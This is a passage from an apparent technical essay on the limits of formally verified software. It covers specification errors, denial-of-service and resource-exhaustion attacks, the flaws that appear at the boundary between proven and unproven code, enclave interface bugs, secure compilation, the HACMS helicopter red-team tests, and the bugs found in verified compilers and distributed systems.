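e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If m and f are both 10%, then 79% of the objections are justified when 30% of the specifications are wrong. When only 1% of the specifications are wrong, 8% of the objections are justified, so people would have to read roughly twelve objections to find one real error.

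Reviews also go out of date. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) has AI agents record the reasons for a judgment and the files they relied on. If one of those files changes, an automatic check fails and an agent has to reconsider the judgment. Better models can later review the old reasons and may find something the first model missed.

Another remedy is to run the specification. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that it can turn a specification into a program that accepts or rejects a given input and output. Such tests need wrong answers as well as right ones. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the problems when tested only on examples that a specification should accept, but 58% when the tests also included examples that it should reject. Tolmach and Klaus suggest a similar method for models of programs, in which the model and the real program run on the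 same generated inputs and their results are compared. This might well have exposed the mistake about ZooKeeper's votes.

Engineers can also prove consequences of the specification before proving anything about the code. For sorting, they could try to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same list are equal. Without the second part of the specification, the attempt fails because 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 are both in order, so both would be allowed. Engineers can also look for a realistic input that satisfies the assumptions, as the checklist for a complete proof requires. This would immediately expose the flaw in the theorem about negative lengths.

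The last remedy is to break the code on purpose and see whether the proof fails. If someone deletes the length check from `store`, the proof of its real specification fails, but the theorem about negative lengths still passes, which shows that this theorem does not protect the buffer. The same test can expose an assumption used in place of a proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such assumptions in Verus can hide a weakened specification while the tool still reports success. Harmless changes can also break a proof, so engineers should look for an input on which the altered program violates the specification.

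Software can make thousands of such changes automatically, but most of them damage existing safeguards, so they are less likely to reveal one that the designers never thought of. In 2005, nobody could have tested the Wi-Fi proof by removing the protection against key reinstallation, because the standard had none.

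## Can a proven program still be stalled or starved of resources?

Many specifications leave out availability, the requirement that a system keep responding. Suppose someone replaces the body of `store` with an endless loop:

```c
void store(const char *msg, unsigned n) {
    while (1) {}
}
```

This version never writes outside the buffer, touches the administrator byte or stores a wrong byte. If the specification contained only these three requirements, a proof checker would accept a proof that it is correct, even though the first message would stall the whole program. Deliberately stalling or crashing a system so that others cannot use it is called a denial-of-service attack.

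### Safety and liveness

A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set P of runs. Then:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P;
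- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

"`store` never writes outside the buffer" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo such a write. "Every call to `store` eventually returns" is a liveness property, because a call might still return no matter how long it has been running.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for example, combines partial correctness (if the program ends, its result is right) with termination (it does end). The two parts need different kinds of proof. For the repaired `store`, the invariant was used to prove partial correctness, and the shrinking quantity n − i was used to prove termination. The endless loop is partially correct for any specification because it never produces a wrong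 result.

A system that does nothing obeys every rule that only forbids actions. The newsletter Computer Things says such a system satisfies all safety properties, but deadlines are an exception. "The server replies within one second" is a safety property, because a server that misses the deadline can't make up for it later, and a server that does nothing violates it. The encyclopedia site WordDisk notes that proving something happens eventually is usually easier than proving it happens by a deadline, since nobody has to count steps.

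A proof that a program will eventually finish may not help users much. A loop that counts to 2^64 provably ends, but at a billion steps per second it takes about 585 years. A program can also run out of memory, or out of stack, the limited area of memory where it keeps track of unfinished function calls.

Published theorems differ in how far they rule out stalling and running out of resources. Runtime Verification proved that a parser written in Rust for Linux never has undefined behavior, whatever its input. Under that theorem, the parser can return normally, fail in a controlled way, or run forever. The no-crash theorems by Anthropic and Theorem are stronger because they require the program to finish with a fixed amount of memory, but they set no time limit.

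### A complexity attack on correct code

A hash table lets a program find items quickly by a key, such as a customer's record by name. A hash function turns each key into a number, which determines the bucket that the item goes into. Before inserting a key, the program compares it with the keys already in that bucket, to avoid storing it twice. Normally each bucket holds only a few keys, so inserting n keys takes about n steps. If all the keys land in one bucket, the second key needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on. The total is

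0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

This practically never happens by chance. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how to make it happen on purpose. One of their targets was the programming language Perl, whose hash function read a key one byte at a time and updated a 32-bit number as it went. They searched for eight-letter strings that return this number to its starting value of zero. Any sequence of such strings also hashes to zero, because the number is back at zero after each one. Half an hour on a 450 MHz processor produced 46 of these strings, and joining three at a time gave 46³ = 97,336 different keys with the same hash.

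| Keys inserted | Steps if the keys spread out | Comparisons if all keys collide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 50 million |
| 97,336 | about 97,000 | about 4.7 billion |

The colliding keys, at 24 letters each, take up only 2.3 MB. Perl took almost two hours to insert them, compared with two seconds for keys designed to collide in a different version of Perl.

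The code is functionally correct throughout. A hash table's specification requires a lookup to return the value last stored under the key, and the slow table does this for every key. Memory safety doesn't help either. Crosby and Wallach note that such attacks work against programs in safe languages.

The attack harms some programs much more than others. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.6 minutes to process the hostile addresses, compared with 10.6 minutes for random ones. Crosby and Wallach also sent packets to Bro, which watches a network for intruders, at less than the speed of a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping up to 71% of its traffic. An intruder could have used the attack to get past it unnoticed.

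Attackers can search for colliding keys in advance on their own computers, so cheap computing and capable AI models help them. One defense is to limit the number of items. The Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default, and even the worst case is harmless for 100 items. But size limits don't always suffice. Crosby and Wallach cite a report that 400 packets per second could overload a four-processor Linux server even though the attacked table had a size limit.

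A program can also use universal hashing, in which it picks its hash function at random from a suitable family and keeps the choice secret. With b buckets, any two keys collide with probability at most 1/b, so the expected number of colliding pairs among n keys is at most n(n − 1)/(2b). For 97,336 keys and 131,072 buckets, that is about 36,000 pairs, compared with 4.7 billion in the attack. The bound assumes that the attacker chooses the keys without knowing the function, so it would no longer hold if a side channel revealed the function.

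The programming guide *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* suggests choosing algorithms by their worst-case performance. A search tree keeps keys in order and finds each one by going left or right at every level. If the keys arrive already sorted, a simple tree becomes a list, but a red-black tree rearranges itself to stay balanced. With n keys it has at most 2 log₂(n + 1) levels, or 33 for 97,336 keys. Inserting all of them takes at most about 3.2 million comparisons, whichever keys the attacker picks.

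### Proving limits on time and stack

Proofs can also bound such worst cases. *Work Bounds for Strongly Joinable Balanced Binary Search Trees* (Haucke, September 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that combining two sets of sizes m and n, with m ≤ n, takes at most time proportional to m log(n/m + 1). Claude Fable 5.1 derived the part about red-black trees. These theorems bound the number of steps only up to a constant factor, so they don't give a time in seconds on any particular computer.

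Limits on the stack need information that the source code lacks. Each function call occupies a piece of the stack, called a frame, until it returns, and the compiler decides how large the frames are. In 2014, Quentin Carbonneaux and colleagues extended the verified compiler CompCert to deal with this. If a function f calls g and later h, then

stack(f) = frame(f) + max(stack(g), stack(h)).

Engineers prove the bound on stack use for the C code, leaving the frame sizes as unknowns that the compiler later fills in. For programs without recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through others), a verified tool finds the bound automatically. For recursive functions, engineers must prove by hand how deep the calls can go. The bound helps only if the operating system provides that much stack.

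Attackers can exploit recursion when its depth depends on their input. cpp-httplib, a C++ library for web servers, had such a flaw in 2026. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-29076*, the library read the names of uploaded files with a pattern-matching routine that used one stack frame per character. If each frame took 200 bytes (an invented figure), a name of about 42,000 characters would fill an 8 MB stack, a common size on Linux, and crash the server.

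cpp-httplib is also one of the libraries in the project by Anthropic and Theorem. To show that the program never exhausts its stack, the proof had to bound the depth of a tree. A function that visits a tree recursively usually needs one frame per level, so in an unbalanced tree an attacker could add a level with every item. C++ libraries normally use red-black trees for their sorted maps. If every item takes up at least one byte of input and the input is smaller than 64 MB, such a tree has at most 52 levels. Without the balancing rule it could have tens of millions. A proof of "no crash" may therefore depend on a fact about the shape of a data structure, even though the theorem never mentions trees.

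Guarantees in seconds or processor cycles also require a timing model of the hardware. The seL4 kernel mostly runs with interrupts switched off, so an urgent signal, such as one from a sensor, may have to wait until the kernel finishes its current task. In 2011, Bernard Blackham and colleagues computed an upper limit on this wait. They worked out the possible paths through the kernel's binary, bounded how often each loop can run, and added up the worst-case time of every instruction, including cache delays. The limit depends on accurate timing data for the processor. Arm has not published the data such an analysis needs for its newer processors, so the limit doesn't carry over to them.

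In a distributed system, a reply also depends on other computers and the network between them. IronFleet, a 2015 project at Microsoft Research, proved both safety and liveness for working distributed programs. One of these programs keeps copies of a service on several servers, and its liveness theorem is that a client that keeps repeating a request eventually gets a reply. The proof assumes that a majority of the servers keep running and that messages between them eventually start to arrive within some fixed time. It also assumes that the network does not deliver packets faster than the servers can process them, which excludes one of the most common denial-of-service attacks.

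### Is Linux closer to memory safety than to availability?

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving claimed that Linux is a few local repairs away from a memory-safe version, but far from any version free of denial-of-service attacks.

A local repair changes one place in the code, as the length check in `store` does. Local repairs suit memory safety because a program is memory-safe if each read and write is. "A few" is still optimistic for a kernel with tens of millions of lines. Some repairs also aren't local, because if one part of the kernel releases memory that another part is still using, programmers may have to reorganize both.

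A shortcut is to have the compiler or the processor check every memory access while the program runs. Fil-C is a compiler that adds such checks. The blogger agarriga (2025), in *Is memory-safe Linux within reach?*, counted 81% of the Linux kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2025 up to that point as memory errors that Fil-C would prevent.

When a check fails inside a kernel, the kernel usually halts the machine. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* describes a flaw that let attackers remotely run their own code on a FreeBSD machine. On CHERI processors, which check the bounds of every pointer, the same attack only forces a reboot. This is a great improvement, but the attacker can still cause a denial of service.

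Safe languages have the same limitation. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* examines Binder, through which apps on more than three billion Android devices communicate with the system. Binder's new Rust version rules out memory errors, but an app that can make it panic (Rust's term for an emergency stop) can still bring down the kernel. When Runtime Verification asked Binder's maintainer what was worth proving, he or she named two properties. One was that no input from an app causes a panic, which engineers can prove piece by piece.

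They can't do the same for the use of shared resources. Suppose a machine has an amount R of memory and client i may use up to rᵢ of it. The machine can serve all k clients only if

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ ≤ R.

No single part of a program can keep total resource use bounded just by keeping to its own limit. *The Limit That Wasn't a Limit* (Tokar, 2026) describes a case in SwiftNIO, a Swift networking library that rejected any header field larger than about 80 KB but didn't limit the number of fields. A million fields of 1,000 bytes each would take up a gigabyte of memory, although each is far below the limit. An earlier version had limited the total to 80 KB, but its developers lost that limit when they switched to another parsing library. Ordinary requests still worked, so nothing drew attention to the loss until the developers added new limits in May 2026. Similarly, *Lean proved this program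 was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing that found flaws in the code around a verified version of zlib, one of which allowed denial of service.

Linux breaks the inequality by design. By default it can grant programs more memory than the computer has, because most programs never use all they request. If memory runs out, the kernel kills a program to free some. To guarantee every program's share, Linux would have to reserve memory in advance and refuse many requests it now grants. Processor time, disk access and the locks that protect shared data raise similar problems. A memory-safe Linux could run today's programs almost unchanged, while a Linux that guaranteed availability would need different rules for what programs may request. Irving is therefore right about the comparison, even if making Linux memory-safe takes more than a few repairs.

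seL4 was designed with stricter rules. A program that wants a new kernel object has to supply the memory for it out of its own share, so it cannot use up the kernel's memory at other programs' expense.

### What no proof about software can prevent

Suppose a server's internet link carries C = 10 gigabits per second. Its users send L = 1 gigabit per second, and an attacker sends A = 99. If the router in front of the link drops packets at random, the share of the users' packets that arrives is

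C / (A + L) = 10%.

A request of five packets then has a one in 100,000 chance of arriving complete on the first attempt. The server's software never receives the missing packets, so no proof about that software can help. The owner needs a larger link, or a provider that filters the flood before it reaches the link. The attacker needs bandwidth more than skill, and usually gets it by taking over other people's computers. Proofs that make those computers harder to hijack could reduce floods.

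Some designers leave availability out from the start. SeKVM, which researchers at Columbia University presented in 2021, is a verified version of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Cloud companies use such software to run many customers' systems on one computer. The researchers moved the functions that protect customers' data into a small core and proved that this core keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and intact even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux. But the rest of Linux still decides when each virtual machine runs, so the attacker can stop any of them from running.

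The core would have to include the scheduler and many device drivers to guarantee availability as well, which would make it much harder to verify. Omitting that guarantee is sensible for a company that mainly fears data theft, since it will notice an outage and can move to another provider, but it would be a bad choice for the software that controls a car's brakes.

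## What can go wrong where proven code meets unproven code?

SeKVM's core is proven, but the rest of Linux around it is not, and most proven components are in a similar position. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* notes that nobody can yet verify all the software in the world, so there will be some boundary between proven and unproven code.

A component's theorem therefore has the form

A ⇒ G,

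where A describes how the component's callers and the services it uses must behave, and G is what the component then guarantees. If A is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees anything about the component.

### A proven function and a false length

The repaired `store` checks that n is at most 16. It also has a precondition, that the message really has n bytes. Suppose an unproven function calls `store` for each packet that arrives from the network, and the first byte of a packet gives the length of the message:

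```c
void on_packet(const unsigned char *packet) {
    store((const char *)packet + 1, packet[0]);
}
```

Someone sends three bytes, the number 16 followed by `Hi`. `store` copies `Hi` and then the 14 bytes that come next in memory. If the service later sends the buffer back, the sender receives those 14 bytes, which might contain another user's password. Heartbleed leaked data in much the same way.

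The proof of `store` is correct, but it covers only calls in which the message has n bytes, and this message had two. Premise 2 of the argument for proofs is false here because the running system violates the precondition included in the model.

`store` tests the limit of 16 itself, so no caller can violate it. *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, by Cok and Leino, proposes a way to write such checks into specifications. A programmer marks a condition with `recommends` instead of the usual `requires`. The verifier still checks that proven callers meet the condition, but the function cannot rely on it. If the condition is false, the function must stop with an error and change nothing. The function's proof then has no precondition, so it also covers hostile callers. Runtime Verification has proved, without assumptions about callers, that the part of Android's Binder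 that decodes incoming data never panics, whatever bytes an app sends.

Not every condition can become a check. A C pointer doesn't carry the length of the data it points to, so `store` cannot determine how long the message is. The network code has the number of bytes that arrived, and `on_packet` would have to get that number and compare.

A proof can even remove protection that ordinary code has, because programmers can use it to justify leaving out a run-time check. Nothing then stops a caller that breaks the precondition. Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code* warns that such a caller can break even memory safety. It also warns about code that the caller supplies. For example, a proven sorting routine might let its caller supply the comparison function. If that function puts a before b, b before c and c before a, no order is correct, and the routine guarantees nothing.

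### Unproven services and missing links

Proven code also calls unproven code, through wrappers whose contracts the prover takes on trust. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* cautions that a wrong contract can subvert the tool's guarantees. (The buffer overflow that *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes was in Lean's own runtime, on which the verified zlib depends.)

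A small amount of unproven code can cause a large share of a project's bugs. HACL*, a verified library of cryptographic algorithms, has 135,000 lines of generated C and 1,800 lines of unproven C that connect it to particular platforms. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that in nine years the library's developers twice found errors in the specifications, and that users more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 lines of connecting code.

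An assumption can also exclude the inputs on which a component fails. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a case in SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. SP1's developers and the company Nethermind had proved theorems about individual RISC-V instructions. One instruction, JALR, adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. RISC-V requires the processor to set the lowest bit of the sum to zero first, so 1001 becomes 1000. SP1 skipped this step and accepted only sums divisible by 4. The theorem about JALR assumed a sum divisible by 4, so it was true but did not cover the bug. SP1 crashed on valid programs with a sum like 1001, and an attacker might have used the crash for denial of service. An ordinary test suite revealed the bug, and the developers fixed it.

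Even if both neighbors have proofs, someone has to prove that they fit together. If one component guarantees G₁ and the next assumes A₂, the missing theorem is

G₁ ⇒ A₂.

Each of SP1's theorems covers one step of one instruction. The assumptions its developers listed include the machinery that combines these steps into a whole run.

### Two correct components that disagree

Suppose a filter rejects every request for the user name `admin` and passes the rest to a server. The filter receives each name together with its length and compares all the bytes. The server follows the C convention that a string ends at the first zero byte. An attacker sends `admin` followed by a zero byte, six bytes in all. The filter lets this through because a six-byte name is not `admin`. The server stops reading at the zero byte and logs the attacker in as `admin`.

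Both programs can have flawless proofs, because their specifications define "name" differently. To rule out the bug, engineers must prove that both programs read every sequence of bytes the same way, or have the filter pass on the name in a form that can be read only one way. Numbers can cause similar bugs, because some machines store the most significant byte first and others store it last. The bytes 0, 0, 0, 16 mean 16 on one machine and 268,435,456 on the other.

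In his May 2026 essay, Buterin writes that interaction bugs, which hide at the interface between two subsystems that people considered separately, are typically the most annoying kind. He thinks that reasoning about a whole system is too hard for humans but not for software that checks proofs. His view supports proving the combined system as well as its parts.

### When the operating system lies

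In the 2000s, researchers began to build systems that run a trusted application on an untrusted operating system. One of them, Overshadow, encrypts the application's memory whenever the operating system is running, so a hostile operating system can neither read the memory nor change it unnoticed. But the application still needs the operating system to supply memory, open files and tell the time.

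Checkoway and Shacham (2013), in *Iago Attacks*, showed that a hostile kernel can take over such an application by giving false answers to its requests. If a program asks for fresh memory, the kernel can return the address of memory the program is already using, so the program overwrites its own data. Their simplest victim was a four-line program that only asks for 100 bytes. They ran ordinary programs on a Linux kernel to which they had added a few hundred lines, and did not attack Overshadow itself.

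A proof about the application would not prevent this if it assumes that newly allocated memory never overlaps memory already in use. That assumption is natural because it holds for any kernel that works correctly.

Programs sometimes use a kernel's answers for purposes unrelated to their meaning. The Apache web server runs as several processes that started with the same random data, so each process mixed in its identification number and the time to make its random numbers different. A malicious kernel could give two processes the same number and time, causing them to repeat a "random" value, and then replay a customer's recorded connection. If the server belonged to a bank, the bank might carry out one transfer twice. Someone who specified identification numbers only as a way to address processes would have missed this attack.

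The application could check the answers, but Checkoway and Shacham point out that this can be nearly as hard as computing them. Programs sometimes have good reasons to place new memory on top of old, so a checker for memory management might need to account for all of the kernel's bookkeeping. Checkoway and Shacham recommend protecting small, special-purpose programs that ask the kernel for little. Checking is more manageable for files. *BesFS* (Shinde and colleagues, 2018) presents a file-system interface and proves it safe against false answers, with 118 lemmas and two main theorems in 3,676 lines of proof.

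A program's requests to the operating system can also leak information. *SGX-LKL* (2019) notes that even the presence or absence of a request can reveal the program's state. If a medical program opens a second file only when a test is positive, its requests reveal the result to the operating system even if the contents of both files stay hidden.

### The entrance to an enclave

Some processors can protect a region of memory, called an enclave, from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Interface code checks data as it enters and leaves the enclave. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) examined this code in eight open-source projects, including ones from Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found 35 vulnerabilities and sorted them into ten classes.

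Many concerned addresses. An outsider passes the enclave the address and length of some input, and the interface code must make sure that the input lies outside the enclave. Otherwise the enclave might overwrite or reveal its own secrets on the outsider's behalf. Let the enclave occupy the addresses from s up to but not including e, and let the input have n bytes starting at a. Then the input is

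- completely inside if s ≤ a and a + n ≤ e;
- completely outside if a + n ≤ s or a ≥ e.

Google's interface code called a library function that correctly tests whether an input lies completely inside the enclave, and accepted the input if the answer was no. But such an input can still be partly inside. If the enclave starts at address 1000, a 20-byte input at address 990 passes the test, although its last ten bytes lie in the enclave. The library function could still have been proven correct, because the mistake was in the interface code, which took "not completely inside" to mean "completely outside".

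Microsoft's code had the same problem as the filter and the server. It copied a string of a given length into the enclave without adding a zero byte at the end, but the code inside the enclave kept reading until it found one. The developers had introduced the length to fix a subtle leak through a side channel, and their fix led to memory corruption.

In other flaws, the interface code checked a value in shared memory and then read it again to use it, so an attacker could change the value in between. A proof doesn't rule this out if it assumes that only the program can change memory. The fix is to copy the value into the enclave first and check the copy.

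Safe languages reduce these problems but do not remove them. One project used Rust's type system to force every outside address through a single checking function. In that function, a sum could exceed the largest 64-bit number and wrap around to a small one, so an address inside the enclave could pass the check. By default, Rust catches such overflows only in test builds. Still, one short function is a much better target for a proof than checks scattered throughout a program.

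### Checks, monitors and walls

Software can generate many boundary checks from the specification. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (2023) describes a framework that turns a proven program's assumptions about unproven code into tests that run whenever control passes between them. These tests come too late if the unproven code has already sent a secret file over the network, so the framework also forces the unproven code to do all its input and output through a monitored library, which checks each operation against a policy before carrying it out.

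Shared memory needs more care, because unproven code may keep an address and use it later. Andrici, Ahman and colleagues (2025) developed *SecRef*, a system that tracks which memory a proven program has shared. It checks the shared memory at run time and guarantees that unproven code leaves the unshared memory unchanged. They used it to build a proven scheduler that runs unproven threads.

All this assumes that unproven code can't bypass the boundary, but in an ordinary C program it can. If a bug lets an attacker control any part of the program that contains `store`, the attacker can set the administrator byte without calling `store`. The usual protection is to put the proven and unproven code in separate processes and let the kernel keep their memory apart, or to use hardware such as CHERI that limits what each pointer can reach. An attacker who controls the unproven code can then only choose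 which messages to send, and a theorem about all messages covers any choice. Using separate processes means copying data and switching between them, and either protection adds the kernel or the hardware to the trusted base.

### Compilers that preserve guarantees

Languages also restrict access between parts of a program, for example by keeping a variable private to one module. Compilation often removes these restrictions, because machine code linked to the module can read any address in the process. A correct compiler doesn't prevent this. CompCert's theorem, for example, covers only whole programs written entirely in the source language.

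Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, worked out what a compiler must guarantee when some parts come from an attacker. Let P be the proven component and P↓ its compiled form. Let C[P] be the program that results from linking P with surrounding code C. For properties of single runs, the requirement is that for every P, every machine-level attacker C and every run t,

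if C[P↓] can produce t, then some source-level C′ exists such that C′[P] can produce t.

In other words, an attacker who writes machine code can cause only what an attacker limited to the source language could also cause. Suppose engineers have proved that P never sends a secret key, whatever source-level code it is linked with. If a machine-level attacker could make P↓ send the key in some run t, then some source-level code linked with P could also produce t, which would contradict the proof.

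Stronger properties need stronger protection:

| Property proved for the source code | What the compiled code must be protected from |
|---|---|
| About single runs, such as "never sends the key" | Attackers changing its data |
| About several runs of one program, such as noninterference | Attackers changing or reading its data |
| About several programs, such as "these two versions behave alike" | Attackers changing or reading its data, or learning its code |

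Protection can come from run-time checks, separate processes, enclaves or special hardware, and the compiler may have to give up some optimizations. Abate and colleagues expect efficient protection to get harder with each row, so they hope at best for a balance between security and efficiency that suits each application. They achieved even the strongest version, but only for a translation between two simple languages. The framework for input and output also achieves it, for programs in a subset of one proof language.

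Such a compiler would not have helped with the false length. `on_packet` is ordinary C, so the guarantee of `store` already fails in the source code, and the compiler has no guarantee to preserve.

### A proven core and insecure edges

Every boundary needs a specification, checks and some form of isolation, so it makes sense to keep boundaries few and narrow. Engineers can put the functions that protect everything else into a small proven core and confine the unproven parts around it. DARPA tested a design like this on a helicopter.

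Buterin expects most software to develop in this direction. He argues that AI will produce a lot of careless code and that people will sometimes be right to accept it, because a program with minor bugs is better than no program. This code belongs at the edges, in sandboxes that grant only the permissions it needs. The core must stay small or even shrink, and developers should use the extra capacity AI gives them to make it more secure. The cores he has in mind include Ethereum, at least part of the operating-system kernel, and the systems behind internet-connected devices. He also hopes for secure hardware, at least for computations that don't need high performance.

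He warns that developers may decide that only the core of a system needs a proof and then suffer a serious attack through another part, or through the hardware.

### When the edge holds what the attacker wants

Designers can check whether confinement is enough by assuming that an attacker fully controls an edge component and asking what its permissions allow. A photo decoder might be allowed only to read one file and return a picture. The worst it can do is return the wrong picture or none, which most people can tolerate. But a mail program has to read and send mail, so an attacker who controls it can send the whole mailbox to a stranger without exceeding its permissions.

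Cryptocurrency shows how much risk can lie outside a proven core. If a thief obtains the key to someone's account and signs a transfer, even a perfectly proven Ethereum would carry it out, because it is designed to accept transfers signed with that key. *Trillion Dollar Security*, published on Ethereum's website, lists stolen keys, hasty approvals and compromised wallet software among the risks to users. According to Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, about 80% of one year's losses began outside the blockchain, for instance with stolen keys or deceived people, where no proof about code would have helped. Nethermind sells verification, so it has little reason to exaggerate this figure.

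Designers can sometimes move the valuable part into its own core. For example, a small separate device can hold the key, show the amount and the recipient on its own screen, and sign only when its owner presses a button. A compromised wallet program on the owner's computer then cannot copy the key or secretly change the recipient, but an owner who presses the button without reading the screen can still lose the money.

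This is harder for the clinic's booking site. The code that decides who may see which medical record needs access to all the records, so confining it doesn't protect them. That code would have to become part of the core, and every rule about parents, receptionists and departing doctors would need a specification.

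## How has proven software fared when people tried to break it?

DARPA tested the idea of a small proven core on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Other researchers have attacked compilers, databases and cryptographic libraries that have proofs.

### A red team inside a helicopter

Two of the HACMS vehicles were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA had a "red team" of professional hackers attack them. The hackers came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). They had six weeks for each test and received all the source code and design documents (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). The team could not touch the vehicles or attack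 their hardware.

Before the researchers changed anything, the red team broke into both aircraft. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team compromised the helicopter's software within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components.

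The researchers then rebuilt the software in three phases. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety, and made the quadcopter discard every message without valid authentication. They installed seL4 on the mission computers, which handle the radio and the camera. On the quadcopter, one partition held the code that communicates with the ground station, and another ran Linux with the camera software, which had not been formally verified.

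After the second phase, DARPA gave the red team administrator rights in the Linux partition to simulate a successful attack on the camera software. Six weeks later, the team had not broken out of the partition or disrupted either vehicle. When it attacked the quadcopter from inside during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA also brought the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021, and Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team announced that nobody had broken in.

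This is good evidence that seL4 keeps partitions apart, because administrator rights in the neighboring partition are about the best starting point an attacker could have. It is weaker evidence for proofs in general, since much of the software was not proven. The theorems covered the kernel, its configuration and some of the communication code. Ivory rules out memory errors but not wrong behavior, and the helicopter's network component was written in ordinary C. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The engineers accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

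The researchers also changed many things at once. For example, the original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, and encrypting it would have stopped some attacks even if none of the software had been proven correct. Nobody gave the red team the same design with an unproven kernel, so the tests can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of better design.

In its final report, the red team said it found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the proven components, and it described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". However, the security requirements did not cover theft of an authorized user's identity, and no software could prevent radio jamming.

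### Random programs against compilers

Compilers are easier to test on a large scale, because a computer can generate the tests. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program prints a number that summarizes its final state. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and the researchers used a majority vote to guess which.

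Csmith has to generate programs with only one correct result, which is difficult because C has 191 kinds of undefined behavior. This function is an example of a valid program that a compiler got wrong:

```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

It should return 0, since 1 is not greater than 255, but the GCC compiler shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux made it return 1.

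Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verification projects, reports totals of 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof, had bugs too. They were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and in its model of the hardware. The compiler-testing tool Csmith found no bugs in the proven parts after about six years of processor time.

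GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and perform more optimizations, so the bug totals overstate the effect of the proof. It is fairer to compare the compilers' middle stages, where optimization happens. The study found bugs there in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert. However, the 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the study could not find bugs in how CompCert translates them.

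The ordinary compilers later matched CompCert on this test. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no errors in it and one in GCC. Another million, run with CompCert 2.1, revealed no errors in CompCert, GCC or Clang, the C compiler based on LLVM. But between 2024 and 2026, LLVM's developers fixed the 124 miscompilations mentioned earlier. A clean run of a million random programs is therefore weak evidence that a compiler will withstand an attacker who can construct an unusual program on purpose.

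People have kept finding bugs in CompCert as well, but not in its proven code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces them to the specification and the unproven parts. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. Ordinary systematic testing could find such mistakes.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and all three have machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and documentation, and also tested the systems with lost and duplicated packets, failing disks and crashing servers. They found 16 bugs:

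| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erases its old snapshot before it has saved the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepts an incorrect program |
| Proven protocols | 0 | |

Some of the bugs in the connecting code would help an attacker. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside a command's arguments, so a client could hide a second command inside the first.

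To show the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of its code so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. If a bank used it, a customer whose computer resent a request after a network fault might pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider protection against duplicates part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code saying so.

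One of the 11 bugs is harder to classify, because it appeared in code generated from proven code. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server called a recursive function to list everything the other had missed. The leading server then ran out of stack and crashed. Verdi's theorem was still true, since it did not cover stack use. Fonseca and colleagues assigned the bug to the layer around the proven code, but it could also be called a gap in the specification.

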